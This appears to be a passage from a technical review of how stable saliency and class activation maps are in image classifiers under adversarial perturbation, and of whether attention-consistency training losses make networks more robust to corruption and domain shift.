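A large change in the score therefore requires a large change in the raw map, but the map can change while the score stays the same. For example, the maps (8, 0, 0, −4) and (0, 0, 0, 4) both have a mean of 1, although their peaks are in opposite corners. Rescaling also hides part of the link between map and score, because a strong map and a weak one can look the same afterward. Researchers have documented all four combinations of stable and unstable maps and predictions.

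### Both hold

Testing a few altered images can't prove that a map is stable, because some other alteration might change it. In *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm called CORGI to prove stability for individual images. The proof covers every altered copy in which no pixel value changes by more than a limit $\delta$.

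1. Calculate the lowest and highest value that each number in the last feature maps could take.
2. Combine these with the classifier's weights to get a lower and an upper bound for each position on the class activation map. For example, if one feature map has a weight of 2 and a value between 3 and 5, and another has a weight of −1 and a value between 1 and 2, the map's value lies between 2 × 3 − 2 = 4 and 2 × 5 − 1 = 9.
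3. Take the $k$ highest positions on the original map. If even the smallest of their lower bounds is at least as high as every upper bound elsewhere, they must remain the $k$ highest.
4. Repeat with other limits to find the largest $\delta$ that passes.

They tested CORGI on German traffic signs of 48 by 48 pixels. The network had four convolutional layers of 8 or 16 filters, average pooling and one linear layer, and was about 92% accurate. For one "no entry" sign, CORGI guaranteed that the 15 highest positions in the map would remain the 15 highest if no pixel value changed by more than 0.0009. An attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.002 replaced one of the 15, and an attack with a limit of 0.07 replaced 12.

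If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0009 is less than a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file, so the guarantee covers no other ordinary image file. The true limit may be higher. On 200 signs from two classes, the smallest change that made an attack succeed was typically about five times the guaranteed one.

CORGI certifies only the map. Other methods certify the network's answer, and Gu and colleagues found that the limit for the answer was almost always larger than the limit for the map. Within CORGI's limit, both usually stay stable. The main obstacle is network size. CORGI takes about a minute per image even on this small network, and its bounds become too loose to be useful on large ones.

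Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended certificates to large networks, including ResNet-152, and to 12 kinds of map, including CAM and Grad-CAM. Their method makes many noisy copies of the image and marks the top $K$% of pixels on each copy's map. It certifies a pixel as important if the pixel is in the top group for more than a fraction $\tau$ of the noisy copies, and as unimportant if it is outside the group equally often. Otherwise it gives no verdict. The guarantee holds, with high statistical confidence, for any change to the image smaller than

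$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, for instance, $R$ is about 0.10. That allows a change of 0.1 to a single value, or about 0.00026 to every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

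The guarantee covers a new map, made by averaging over noise and labelling each pixel "important" or "unimportant", not the heatmap a user would normally see. LRP and RISE gave the best balance of stability, localisation and faithfulness in these tests.

### Both change

An ordinary adversarial attack usually changes the map along with the prediction. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) pasted a computed patch of 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the image, into a corner away from the main object. On 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the patch changed VGG-19's prediction to a randomly chosen wrong class 99.98% of the time. Grad-CAM's map for the wrong class placed 76% of its heat on the patch. The patch was the only change to the image, so it must have caused the error, and the map was right to highlight it.

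How much a map seems to change depends on which class it shows. Software normally shows the map for the network's current answer, which is a different class after a successful attack. Subramanya and colleagues also attacked 5,000 images with faint changes spread over the whole picture, and found that Grad-CAM's maps for the original class before and after the attack still overlapped by 77%. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) reports that attacks strengthened the CAM region for the attacker's target class. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) compares the maps for both the original and target classes, such as the "monkey" and "fish" maps of a monkey photograph that the network labels a "fish" after an attack.

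### Only the map changes

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for tiny changes to an image that would alter the heatmap without changing the network's prediction. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network, SqueezeNet, had classified correctly. They tested three kinds of pixel-level map: plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity with its activity on a reference image. No pixel value could change by more than 8 levels out of 255.

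The attacks changed the maps drastically, but the predicted class stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the highlighted region moved to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients were the hardest to alter.

Even with random noise of the same size, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. But the overall shape of the maps did not change substantially. Much of the loss came from neighbouring pixels swapping ranks, which a viewer might not notice.

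Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target of their choice. They tested six pixel-level methods on VGG-16, using 100 random ImageNet images for each. For example, a barely visible change to a dog photograph gave it the heatmap of a cat photograph. The predicted class stayed the same for every image, and the network's outputs typically changed by only about 0.001. The attack also worked on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121.

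Neither study tested CAM or Grad-CAM, and there is less evidence about those maps. Singh and colleagues show one example of a Grad-CAM++ map manipulated in the same way, for a photograph of a bird. Gu and colleagues altered CAM's maps for traffic signs, but their attack did not require the network's prediction to stay the same.

### Why a small step can turn a gradient

Suppose a network takes two pixels and outputs the larger value, $S = \max(x_1, x_2)$. For the image (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0), so a gradient map gives all the importance to the first pixel. If each pixel changes by 0.01 to give the image (0.99, 1.00), the output is still 1, but the gradient turns by 90 degrees to (0, 1) and the map gives all the importance to the second pixel.

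Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. All the images that produce the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface leaves the output unchanged, but where the surface bends sharply, the gradient turns quickly. If $n(x)$ is the gradient rescaled to a length of 1, then

$$\lVert n(x) - n(x') \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}| \, d(x, x') \le \beta \, C \, d(x, x').$$

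Here $d$ is the distance between the images along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The number $\beta$ measures how abruptly the network's units switch on. The usual rule, which sets negative values to zero, has a sharp corner where the curvature has no upper limit, like the corner in the example where the two pixels are equal.

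They propose calculating the map with a smoother rule, $\frac{1}{\beta} \log(1 + e^{\beta z})$, with a $\beta$ of about 1. In the example, the gradient then moves only from (0.5025, 0.4975) to (0.4975, 0.5025). The method recovered the original maps from manipulated images for every kind of map they considered. However, the smoothed map describes a slightly different network from the one that classified the image.

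Ghorbani and colleagues add that images are vulnerable because they contain so many numbers. For a small change $\delta$, the gradient changes by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In a network with a single unit, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, the relative change in each pixel's importance is

$$\frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)} \, (w \cdot \delta).$$

If each pixel value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction, $w \cdot \delta$ equals $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For weights of equal size and a fixed total length, that sum grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, which is 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and 55 for one of 32 by 32. This fits their finding that the small images of CIFAR-10 were harder to attack. But with only one unit, the perturbation changes every pixel's importance by the same factor, so the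 map would look the same after rescaling. The highlighted region can move only in a network with more units, as in the two-pixel example.

Curvature remains the standard explanation, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) repeats it. The paper notes that smoother units can make a network less accurate and that explicit penalties on curvature don't scale easily. It proposes getting the same benefit from the way the network trains.

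The argument applies to pixel gradients, but it changes for class activation maps. In a ResNet, the map is a sum of feature maps with fixed weights. The feature maps vary continuously with the pixels, so the map cannot jump at a corner in the network's function as a gradient can. It can still change quickly if the feature maps do, so its stability depends on the network's steepness rather than its curvature. In VGG-16, Grad-CAM's weights are gradients through the fully connected layers, so they can jump.

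Training can also make maps more stable. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) reports much more stable gradient maps on handwritten digits, with little effect on accuracy. Singh and colleagues measured both adversarial robustness and the stability of integrated gradients maps. They measured stability by how many of the top-ranked pixels stayed in the top group under attack.

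| Images | Training | Overlap of top pixels | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 40.3% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | On attacked images | 69.0% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | For stable maps | 92.9% | 37.6% |
| House numbers | Ordinary | 60.4% | 0% |
| House numbers | On attacked images | 39.7% | 50.1% |
| House numbers | For stable maps | 61.4% | 43.6% |

On the house-number dataset, training on attacked images made the predictions far more robust but the maps less stable. On both datasets, the network with the most stable maps did not have the most robust predictions.

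### A shift that changes nothing for the network

These attacks change the image, so the network may process it differently even if its answer stays the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) removed this possibility in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second version for values from −1 to 0, with the same weights but first-layer biases that cancel the shift. For instance, a unit with a weight of 2 and a bias of 0 outputs 1 for a pixel of 0.5. After the shift the pixel is −0.5, and a bias of 2 brings the output back to 1. The two networks do the same calculation from the first layer's output onwards.

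Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value gave different maps, as did LRP. In the example, the product changes from 2 × 0.5 = 1 to 2 × (−0.5) = −1. Integrated gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was a black image, which shifts along with the data, but not when it was an image of zeros. When a different shift added a chequered pattern to every image, the pattern appeared in the integrated gradients maps even with a black baseline.

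Zero means black in the first network and white in the second, so a defender of these methods could fairly say that the two maps use different baselines. But a user who sees only the heatmap can't tell which baseline it uses.

Kindermans and colleagues did not test CAM or Grad-CAM, but both should pass. Both methods depend on the feature maps and the layers after them, which are the same in the two networks if any padding around the image shifts too.

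### When an unstable map is correct

Ghorbani and colleagues cautioned that their attacks do not prove the methods wrong. A gradient correctly measures how sensitive the network is at one exact image, both before and after the attack, so if the two maps differ, it is because the network itself is fragile. For example, a network that outputs the larger of two pixels responds only to the first pixel at (1.00, 0.99) and only to the second at (0.99, 1.00). Subramanya and colleagues raised the related objection that the altered image may contain stronger evidence for the same class in a new place, in which case the map should move.

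So a changed map is a fault only if what the network relies on has stayed the same. This holds for the input shift. It also holds for the network that Taimeskhanov and colleagues built, which cannot see the bottom of the image, when only that part changes. Putting a different animal there would normally change Grad-CAM's heatmap in that area, but it could not change the network's output.

Even where neither condition clearly holds, the attacks limit what a user can conclude. A gradient map may be correct for one scan and wrong for another that looks the same to a doctor, so it is a poor basis for general statements about which features the network uses. Stability alone doesn't make a map informative either. Fake-CAM, which is 1 everywhere except in one corner, is the same for every image, so it can't explain any particular decision.

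### Only the prediction changes

A map can also stay in place while the answer changes. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this for CAM on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, using 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each network. Their attack changed the answer to a random wrong class every time, with almost 100% confidence, yet the highlighted region overlapped with the original by more than half (shared area divided by combined area). The attack also worked on a competition-winning classifier of skin lesions.

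This result does not prove that the maps were wrong, because the attack changed pixels all over the image, including those on the object, and may have put real evidence for the wrong class there. The patch experiment is more informative because we know where the cause of the error is. Subramanya and colleagues computed a second kind of patch, designed to cause an error while the map shows little heat on the patch.

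| Network | Patch | Answer changed to the chosen class | Grad-CAM heat on the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | Ordinary | 99.98% | 76.3% |
| VGG-19 | Modified | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 100% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-34 | Modified | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 71.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | Modified | 93.6% | 5.3% |

A map with the same value everywhere would have 8.2% of its heat on the patch, so Grad-CAM no longer singled out the region that caused the error. The modified patch was less reliable, especially on VGG-19, where it failed on more than a fifth of the images.

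The result for ResNet-34 is consistent with Grad-CAM being exact there, apart from the cut-off, because it is exact only for positions on the last grid. A patch in the corner of the image can raise the class score through grid positions elsewhere. The map then correctly shows which grid positions the score comes from, but a user who reads it as a map of pixels looks in the wrong place.

Comparing several kinds of map offers some protection, since Zhang and colleagues found that an attack designed for one kind often failed on a very different kind. But one attack can still affect two kinds. On a network trained with object outlines to improve its Grad-CAM maps, modifying the patch reduced its share of the heat from 38% to 3% in Grad-CAM and from 80% to 32% in an occlusion map. The 32% is still about four times the patch's share of the image.

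### Changing the network instead of the image

Maps can also change because the network changes. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 to produce misleading heatmaps. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet typically fell by about two percentage points. In one retrained ResNet-50, Grad-CAM highlighted the edges of the picture regardless of where the object was. By the paper's criterion, this manipulation succeeded on 97.3% of 10,000 validation images, while accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.2%. Unlike an attack on a single photograph, the retraining also changed the maps for images it had not used.

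The retrained network might have started to use different regions, in which case the new maps would be right. Heo and colleagues checked this on a DenseNet-121 by removing parts of the images. Removing regions in the order given by the original maps harmed the original and retrained networks almost equally. Following the new maps' order did less harm than removing regions in random order. Such tests have known faults, but the comparison suggests that the retrained network still relied on the same regions.

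A theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows why this is possible for gradient maps. Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and a network's gradient also depends on its outputs outside that part. Suppose two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equal in every real image. Then the networks $S = x_1 + x_2$ and $S = 12x_1 - 10x_2$ give the same output for every real image, but their gradients are (1, 1) and (12, −10).

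Class activation maps can similarly change while every probability stays the same, as Oh and Noh showed. The layers before the last grid may also carry evidence from the object to other positions. In both cases a ResNet's map still adds up exactly to the class score, so an exact sum doesn't rule out either problem.

Heo and colleagues also altered the Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet-50 trained on attacked images. The network kept its accuracy under attack, so its robustness did not depend on keeping the original maps. SmoothGrad maps, which average over many noisy copies of an image, were harder to alter without losing accuracy. Making them misleading lowered top-5 accuracy by about ten percentage points.

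A training loss can therefore change a heatmap without changing what the network relies on. Attention consistency losses penalize differences between the maps of an image and its altered copy. Such a loss may fall because the network has learned to use the same evidence in both images, or because only the maps have become more alike. To tell which, researchers have to measure something other than the maps, such as accuracy on altered images.

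## Why consistent maps might make a network robust

Attention consistency losses go back to Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Attention Consistency under Image Transforms for Multi-Label Image Classification*. Their starting point was data augmentation, the standard practice of training on altered copies of images with the original labels. A flipped photograph of someone in sunglasses keeps the label "sunglasses". Guo and colleagues argued that the heatmap should follow the flip too, because a person would look for the sunglasses in the mirrored place. If $t$ is the alteration and $A(x)$ is the map of image $x$, they wanted

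$$A(t(x)) = t(A(x)).$$

This requirement is equivariance, applied to the map. An ordinary ResNet-50's maps did not meet it for flips, even after the network was trained on flipped images. Convolution is equivariant to shifts, but not to flips, rotations or changes of size.

Their method runs an image and an altered copy through the same network, makes a class activation map for every label, and adds the mean squared difference between the two sets of maps to the classification loss. They tested it on photographs of people with 14 labels, such as "hat" and "jeans", and measured mean average precision, which is high when the network ranks people who have an attribute above those who don't. ResNet-50 scored 83.4% without augmentation, 84.2% with flipped copies, and 86.3% with flipped copies and the map loss. With shifted copies, the map loss raised the score only 0.2 points above augmentation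 alone, which would be expected if convolution already keeps the maps consistent when an image shifts.

These scores come from ordinary test images, so they are evidence of better accuracy but not of greater robustness. In other early work, the goal was to improve the maps themselves. In segmentation, the task of outlining objects, a class activation map can serve as a rough outline. *Self-supervised Scale Equivariant Network for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2019) required maps to stay consistent when an image is resized. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Equivariant Attention Mechanism for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, extended this requirement to other geometric changes and explained why ordinary training doesn't produce such consistency. Classification only requires the same answer for an image and its transformed version, and very different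 maps can give the same answer after average pooling.

### The general loss

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, state the training objective in a form that covers most of these methods:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \, D\big(t(A(x)),\, A(t(x))\big).$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $D$ measures the distance between two maps, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight that distance gets. Noise and fog don't move anything in the image, so in these cases $t$ leaves the map unchanged and $D$ compares the clean image's map directly with the corrupted image's map.

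Papers differ on which class's map to compare. Guo and colleagues compared the maps for every label. *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning* (Pillai, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2021) used the Grad-CAM map for the class that the network ranks highest on the original image, and kept that class for the altered copy. If each image's own top class were used instead, the loss would compare maps of two different classes whenever the alteration changed the network's answer.

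The weight $\lambda$ matters as well. In Pillai and colleagues' tests of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the share of the heatmap inside a box around the object rose from 54.5% without the loss to 66.2% at $\lambda = 0.5$, then fell to 52.6% at $\lambda = 2$. Accuracy was 69.8% without the loss and at most 67.0% with it.

### The argument and its weak points

The formula does not explain why agreement between maps should make a network robust. The case for that rests on five premises:

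1. The map shows the evidence that the network uses.
2. When a network misclassifies an altered image, its map has shifted.
3. The shift helps to cause the error.
4. Penalising the shift changes the evidence that the network uses, and not only the map.
5. The benefit carries over to alterations that were absent from training.

Even an exact map shows only where the evidence is, so it can stay the same while the evidence changes. For example, a feature that detects a dog's ears might add 8 to the class score at one position. In a noisy copy of the image, that feature might stop responding while a feature that detects speckled texture adds 8 at the same position. The two maps would be identical, although the network now relies on the noise.

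Jiao and colleagues likewise argue that two Grad-CAM maps can agree even if the network did not use corresponding evidence. They replaced the heatmap with a search that divides the image into 16 regions and reveals them one by one, most useful first, until the network's score for its original answer reaches 0.7. Training then makes the network favour the corresponding regions, in the same order, in an altered copy of the image. With a transformer network, accuracy on noisy images was 45.5% when training matched only the final set of regions and 53.1% when it also matched their order. Accuracy on clean images differed by at most 0.02 points between the two methods.

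*AR2* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025), which presents a method for repairing networks that fail on corrupted images, reports that corruption shifts or breaks up the maps and that this correlates strongly with lower accuracy. But map changes and errors don't always occur together. In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023), networks correctly classified animals at an unfamiliar camera site even though Grad-CAM also highlighted tree branches. Jiao and colleagues describe an ordinary network that labelled a rotated milk can a cocktail shaker, although the map's focus had not changed.

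Changes in maps and answers could also be correlated simply because heavier corruption causes both, or because the displayed map switches to another class when the answer does. A fair test would fix the class and the severity of the corruption, then compare the maps of images the network gets right with those of images it gets wrong.

A shift in the map may be only a symptom of damaged features, which can also cause the error. Suppose an ear feature contributes 8 in the top left corner and a grass feature contributes 2 in the bottom right, so the map is (8, 0, 0, 2). If blur reduces the ear feature's contribution to 1, the map becomes (1, 0, 0, 2) and its peak moves from the dog to the grass. The weaker ear feature also lowers the class score, which is the map's average when the bias is zero, from 2.5 to 0.75, so the class now loses to a rival with a score of 1.

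A ResNet also doesn't choose a region and then examine it. The map only shows how the class score arises, and nothing later in the network depends on it. The map should sometimes move, such as when fog hides a dog's head and the network has to rely on the tail.

Penalising a change in the map can still help if the easiest way to remove the change is to fix the features that caused it. For example, training could bring the top left corner back to 8 by teaching earlier layers to detect blurred ears. The benefit would then come from more robust features, and a loss that compared the feature maps directly might work as well.

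**Whether the loss changes the evidence.** A consistency loss might change only the maps, as Heo and colleagues' retraining apparently did.

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) compares ResNet-50 networks trained with and without Pillai and colleagues' loss to classify brain tumours in MRI scans of 233 patients. With the loss, the map's highest point lay inside the tumour in 36.0% of images, up from 27.2%, and the tumour's share of the whole map rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. Tests of faithfulness gave mixed results. Insertion improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and a third score, based on removing whole regions, stayed at 0.57.

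Akter and colleagues conclude that a map can move onto the tumour without becoming more faithful. But the network may still have come to rely more on the tumour, because a map that followed such a change would have been about as faithful as before. Covering the tumour and comparing how far each network's class score falls would test this more directly. The study used a single random seed and did not measure how consistent the maps were.

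The benefit may not carry over to changes missing from training, because the loss can only compare an image with altered copies that researchers know how to make. In one example from Guo and colleagues, training on flips made the map for "T-shirt" highly consistent under flips but less so under scaling. Training on scaling had the opposite effect. Zhang, Wang and Zhao acknowledge that their method needs examples of the corruption it is meant to repair, which may limit its use against new kinds of corruption.

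Akter and colleagues point out that a map can also consistently highlight a shortcut. A hospital tag, for example, stays in the same corner of an X-ray however blurry the image is, so a network that relies on the tag may have very stable maps and still fail at a hospital that doesn't use tags.

### What matching raw maps enforces

Part of the argument doesn't depend on any of these premises if the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, as ResNet-50 does, because matching the raw maps then also matches the predictions.

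Let $d(i)$ be the difference at position $i$ between the map of the altered image and the original map after the same alteration. The class score is the map's mean plus a bias. Flipping a map leaves its mean unchanged, so the mean of $d$ is exactly the change in the class score, $\Delta S_c$. For any set of numbers, the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. Hence

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_i d(i)^2 = (\Delta S_c)^2 + \text{Var}(d).$$

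The left side is the squared-error loss for one class. A variance cannot be negative, so

$$|\Delta S_c| \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} \sum_i d(i)^2}.$$

The change in the class score is at most the root mean squared change in the map. This bound also holds for noise and blur, which leave positions unchanged. It is only approximate for cropping and resizing, because they can move evidence off the grid or change how much of the grid it covers.

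Squared error on raw maps therefore combines two losses, one that penalises differences between the class scores and one that penalises any change in how the evidence is spread over the grid. If training with this combined loss makes a network more robust, that may be entirely because the class scores agree.

To keep the network's answer from changing, the loss has to cover the maps of the other classes too. Suppose the root mean squared change in each class's map is at most 0.5. If the top class scores 2 and the runner-up scores 0, the top class cannot fall below 1.5 and no other class can rise above 0.5, so the answer stays the same. If the loss covers only the top class, the runner-up's score could rise enough to overtake it. The bound applies only to images on which the maps agree, and a low training loss does not guarantee that they will agree on new images.

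### What rescaling loses

Several methods rescale the maps before comparing them, which breaks the link with the class score. Cugu, Mancini and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Consistency on Visual Corruptions for Single-Source Domain Generalization*, apply a softmax over positions. This turns a map into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$p(i) = \frac{e^{M_c(i)/T}}{\sum_j e^{M_c(j)/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the shares concentrate on the peaks. To compare the shares $p$ and $q$ of two maps, they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With $m = (p + q)/2$, it is

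$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_i p(i) \log \frac{p(i)}{m(i)} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_i q(i) \log \frac{q(i)}{m(i)}.$$

It is 0 for identical shares and approaches $\log 2$, about 0.69, when the shares hardly overlap.

Another option is correlation, which subtracts each map's mean and divides by its spread, so only their patterns are compared. Pillai and colleagues use cosine similarity on Grad-CAM maps whose negative values are already zero. Cosine similarity is the same calculation as correlation, but without subtracting the means.

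The table compares the map (8, 0, 0, 0) with three altered versions, for a bias of zero and a temperature of 1.

| Altered map | Class score | Mean squared error | Jensen-Shannon | 1 − correlation | 1 − cosine, after cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, −3, −3, −3) | 2 → −1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 2 → 1 | 4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 8) | 2 → 2 | 32 | 0.69 | 1.33 | 1 |

In the first row, every value falls by 3. Softmax depends only on the differences between values, so the two maps are identical after softmax. The class score drops from 2 to −1, which is below another class's score of 0, so the network now predicts the wrong class. All three rescaled distances are zero, so the consistency loss does nothing to prevent this error.

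In the last row, by contrast, all the evidence has moved to the opposite corner, but the class score is still 2, so the class still beats a rival that scores 0. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is nevertheless almost at its maximum. A loss on rescaled maps can therefore give no penalty to a change that reverses the network's answer and a heavy penalty to one that doesn't affect it.

In practice, most methods also apply the classification loss to the altered copies, which usually guards against the error in the first row. But this is ordinary augmentation, so any robustness it brings can't be attributed to the maps.

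Squared error depends on the scale of the maps, so halving every map cuts the loss to a quarter without making the patterns any more alike. The classification loss counteracts this shrinking, since confident answers need large differences between scores. Cugu and colleagues found that the Jensen-Shannon divergence worked better than squared error in their tests.

### The flat map and the safeguards against it

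The easiest way to make two maps agree is to make both of them flat, since a map with the same value everywhere looks the same after a flip or a rotation. This need not reduce accuracy, because (2, 2, 2, 2) gives the same class score as (8, 0, 0, 0). A deep network can spread its evidence this way because each position on the last grid draws on a wide area of the image. When both maps are flat, a consistency loss that uses softmax shares or cosine similarity is at its minimum whatever the class scores are. With squared error on raw maps, the variance disappears and the loss penalizes only differences between the class scores.

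Pillai and colleagues produced this failure deliberately by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a plain squared distance between rescaled heatmaps. Only 39.8% of the heat fell inside the box around the object, compared with 54.8% after ordinary training and 71.8% with their full method. Accuracy didn't reveal the failure, since it was 74.8% with the plain distance and 74.6% with the full method. Wang and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they compared two maps refined by an extra module. The network soon assigned every pixel in an image to the same class.

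The full method of Pillai and colleagues, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), also requires the maps of different images to differ. For image $i$ in a batch of $n$, each with its own alteration $t_j$, the loss is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(t_i(A(x_i)), A(t_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\big(\text{sim}(t_i(A(x_i)), A(t_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)},$$

where sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 0.5. If all the maps are flat, all the similarities are equal and the loss is $\log n$, or 3.47 for 32 images. On batches of that size, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 3.15 and one trained with CGC scored 2.64. The safeguard has a cost, because it also pushes apart the maps of two photographs that both show a dog in the centre, although those maps should be alike.

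Li, Qiao and colleagues train on images from several sources and add a penalty on the sum of the map's absolute values. For class activation maps, this is a weak defence in theory. The maps (2, 2, 2, 2) and (8, 0, 0, 0) have the same sum and the same class score, so the penalty does not favour the concentrated one.

Other methods use a target that is less likely to collapse. Wang and colleagues compare each refined map with the unrefined map of the other copy. AR2 matches both the clean and the corrupted map to the clean map of a frozen copy of the original network, which also encourages the repaired network to keep any shortcut in that map. Cugu and colleagues instead train the network to produce flat maps for absent classes. This removes false peaks but does not by itself stop the correct class's map from flattening.

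### Controls for a fair test

Training a network with a consistency loss also trains it on altered images, and may make its predictions and features more consistent too. An experiment therefore needs five controls to show that the consistent maps made the network more robust.

- **The same augmentation without the loss.** In Guo and colleagues' test, flipped copies alone accounted for 0.8 of the 2.9 points gained over training without augmentation.
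- **Matching of predictions.** Squared error on raw maps already contains a penalty on changes in the class score, so the natural comparison is a network trained with that penalty alone. With flips, Guo and colleagues got 85.4% from matching the label predictions and 86.3% from matching the maps. Since augmentation alone gave 84.2%, matching predictions delivered more than half of the remaining gain.
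- **Matching of features.** This tests whether the map adds anything to a direct demand for stable feature maps. In the same experiment, matching features gave 85.1%.
- **Unseen perturbations.** The test should include kinds of damage that were absent from training. A network that has trained on moderate blur and then copes with heavy blur may only have learned about blur.
- **Several random seeds.** On a set of bird photographs, Pillai and colleagues trained each network three times. Ordinary training averaged 80.1% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and CGC averaged 81.5%. Guo and colleagues give no such spread for their comparison, so their lead of 0.9 points for maps over predictions could be chance.

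## Results under corruption, new domains and geometric change

Researchers have tested map consistency on noisy and blurred images, on paintings and drawings, and on rotated or rescaled photographs. None of the main studies has all five controls. The study by Cugu and colleagues comes closest, lacking only a comparison with feature matching.

### What matching predictions achieves

Before crediting maps with a gain in robustness, we need to know how much of it is possible without them. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, trained networks on randomly altered images and matched the predictions instead of the maps:

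1. Pick one to three simple operations at random, such as a rotation, and apply them to the image in sequence. Do this three times.
2. Blend the three results with random weights, then blend the outcome with the original image.
3. Make two such copies, and compute the class probabilities for the original and both copies.
4. Add a penalty to the classification loss, equal to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the three sets of probabilities.

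If a two-class network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original and one copy but 0.3 for the other, the divergence is 0.19. If all three probabilities are 0.9, the divergence is zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues left out of training every operation that overlaps with the test corruptions, including noise, blur and changes of brightness or contrast. Their results therefore measure robustness to corruptions the network never saw in training. They also tested the parts of the method separately. These are the error rates of a Wide ResNet, a broader version of ResNet, on corrupted versions of two datasets of small images.

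| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random operations | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random operations and matched predictions | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Blended operations | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Blended operations and matched predictions (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the blended images account for 13.8 of the 15.7 points gained, and matching predictions accounts for the other 1.9. On CIFAR-100-C, matching predictions adds 3.9 points. A map loss would have to beat these figures to show that the benefit comes from the maps rather than from agreement in general.

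The full method also worked on larger images, lowering ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 80.6 to 68.4 and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. On clips in which an image gradually changes, its predictions switched less often between neighbouring frames, with the rate falling from 57.2% to 37.4% of AlexNet's.

*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) tests a method that penalises predictions that change under noise and blur, and also widens the margin between classes. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rose from 46.1% to 51.2% for a small ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, and from 40.5% to 42.7% for ResNet-34. Accuracy also rose by 0.8 points on weather corruptions and 1.3 points on digital ones, neither of which overlaps with the training perturbations. Part of the benefit thus carried over to new kinds of corruption without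 any use of maps. But both networks started well below the standard Wide ResNet in the AugMix experiments, which was right about 73% of the time on corrupted images.

### From photographs to paintings and sketches

Cugu and colleagues' method, Attention Consistency on Visual Corruptions (ACVC), applies map consistency to a different problem, in which a network trained only on photographs must recognise the same classes in paintings, cartoons or sketches.

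ACVC makes one corrupted copy of each training photograph, using one of 22 corruptions at a random severity. Nineteen of the 22 come from ImageNet-C (its 15 standard and four extra corruptions). Training on them would invalidate a test on ImageNet-C, but Cugu and colleagues tested on other kinds of pictures.

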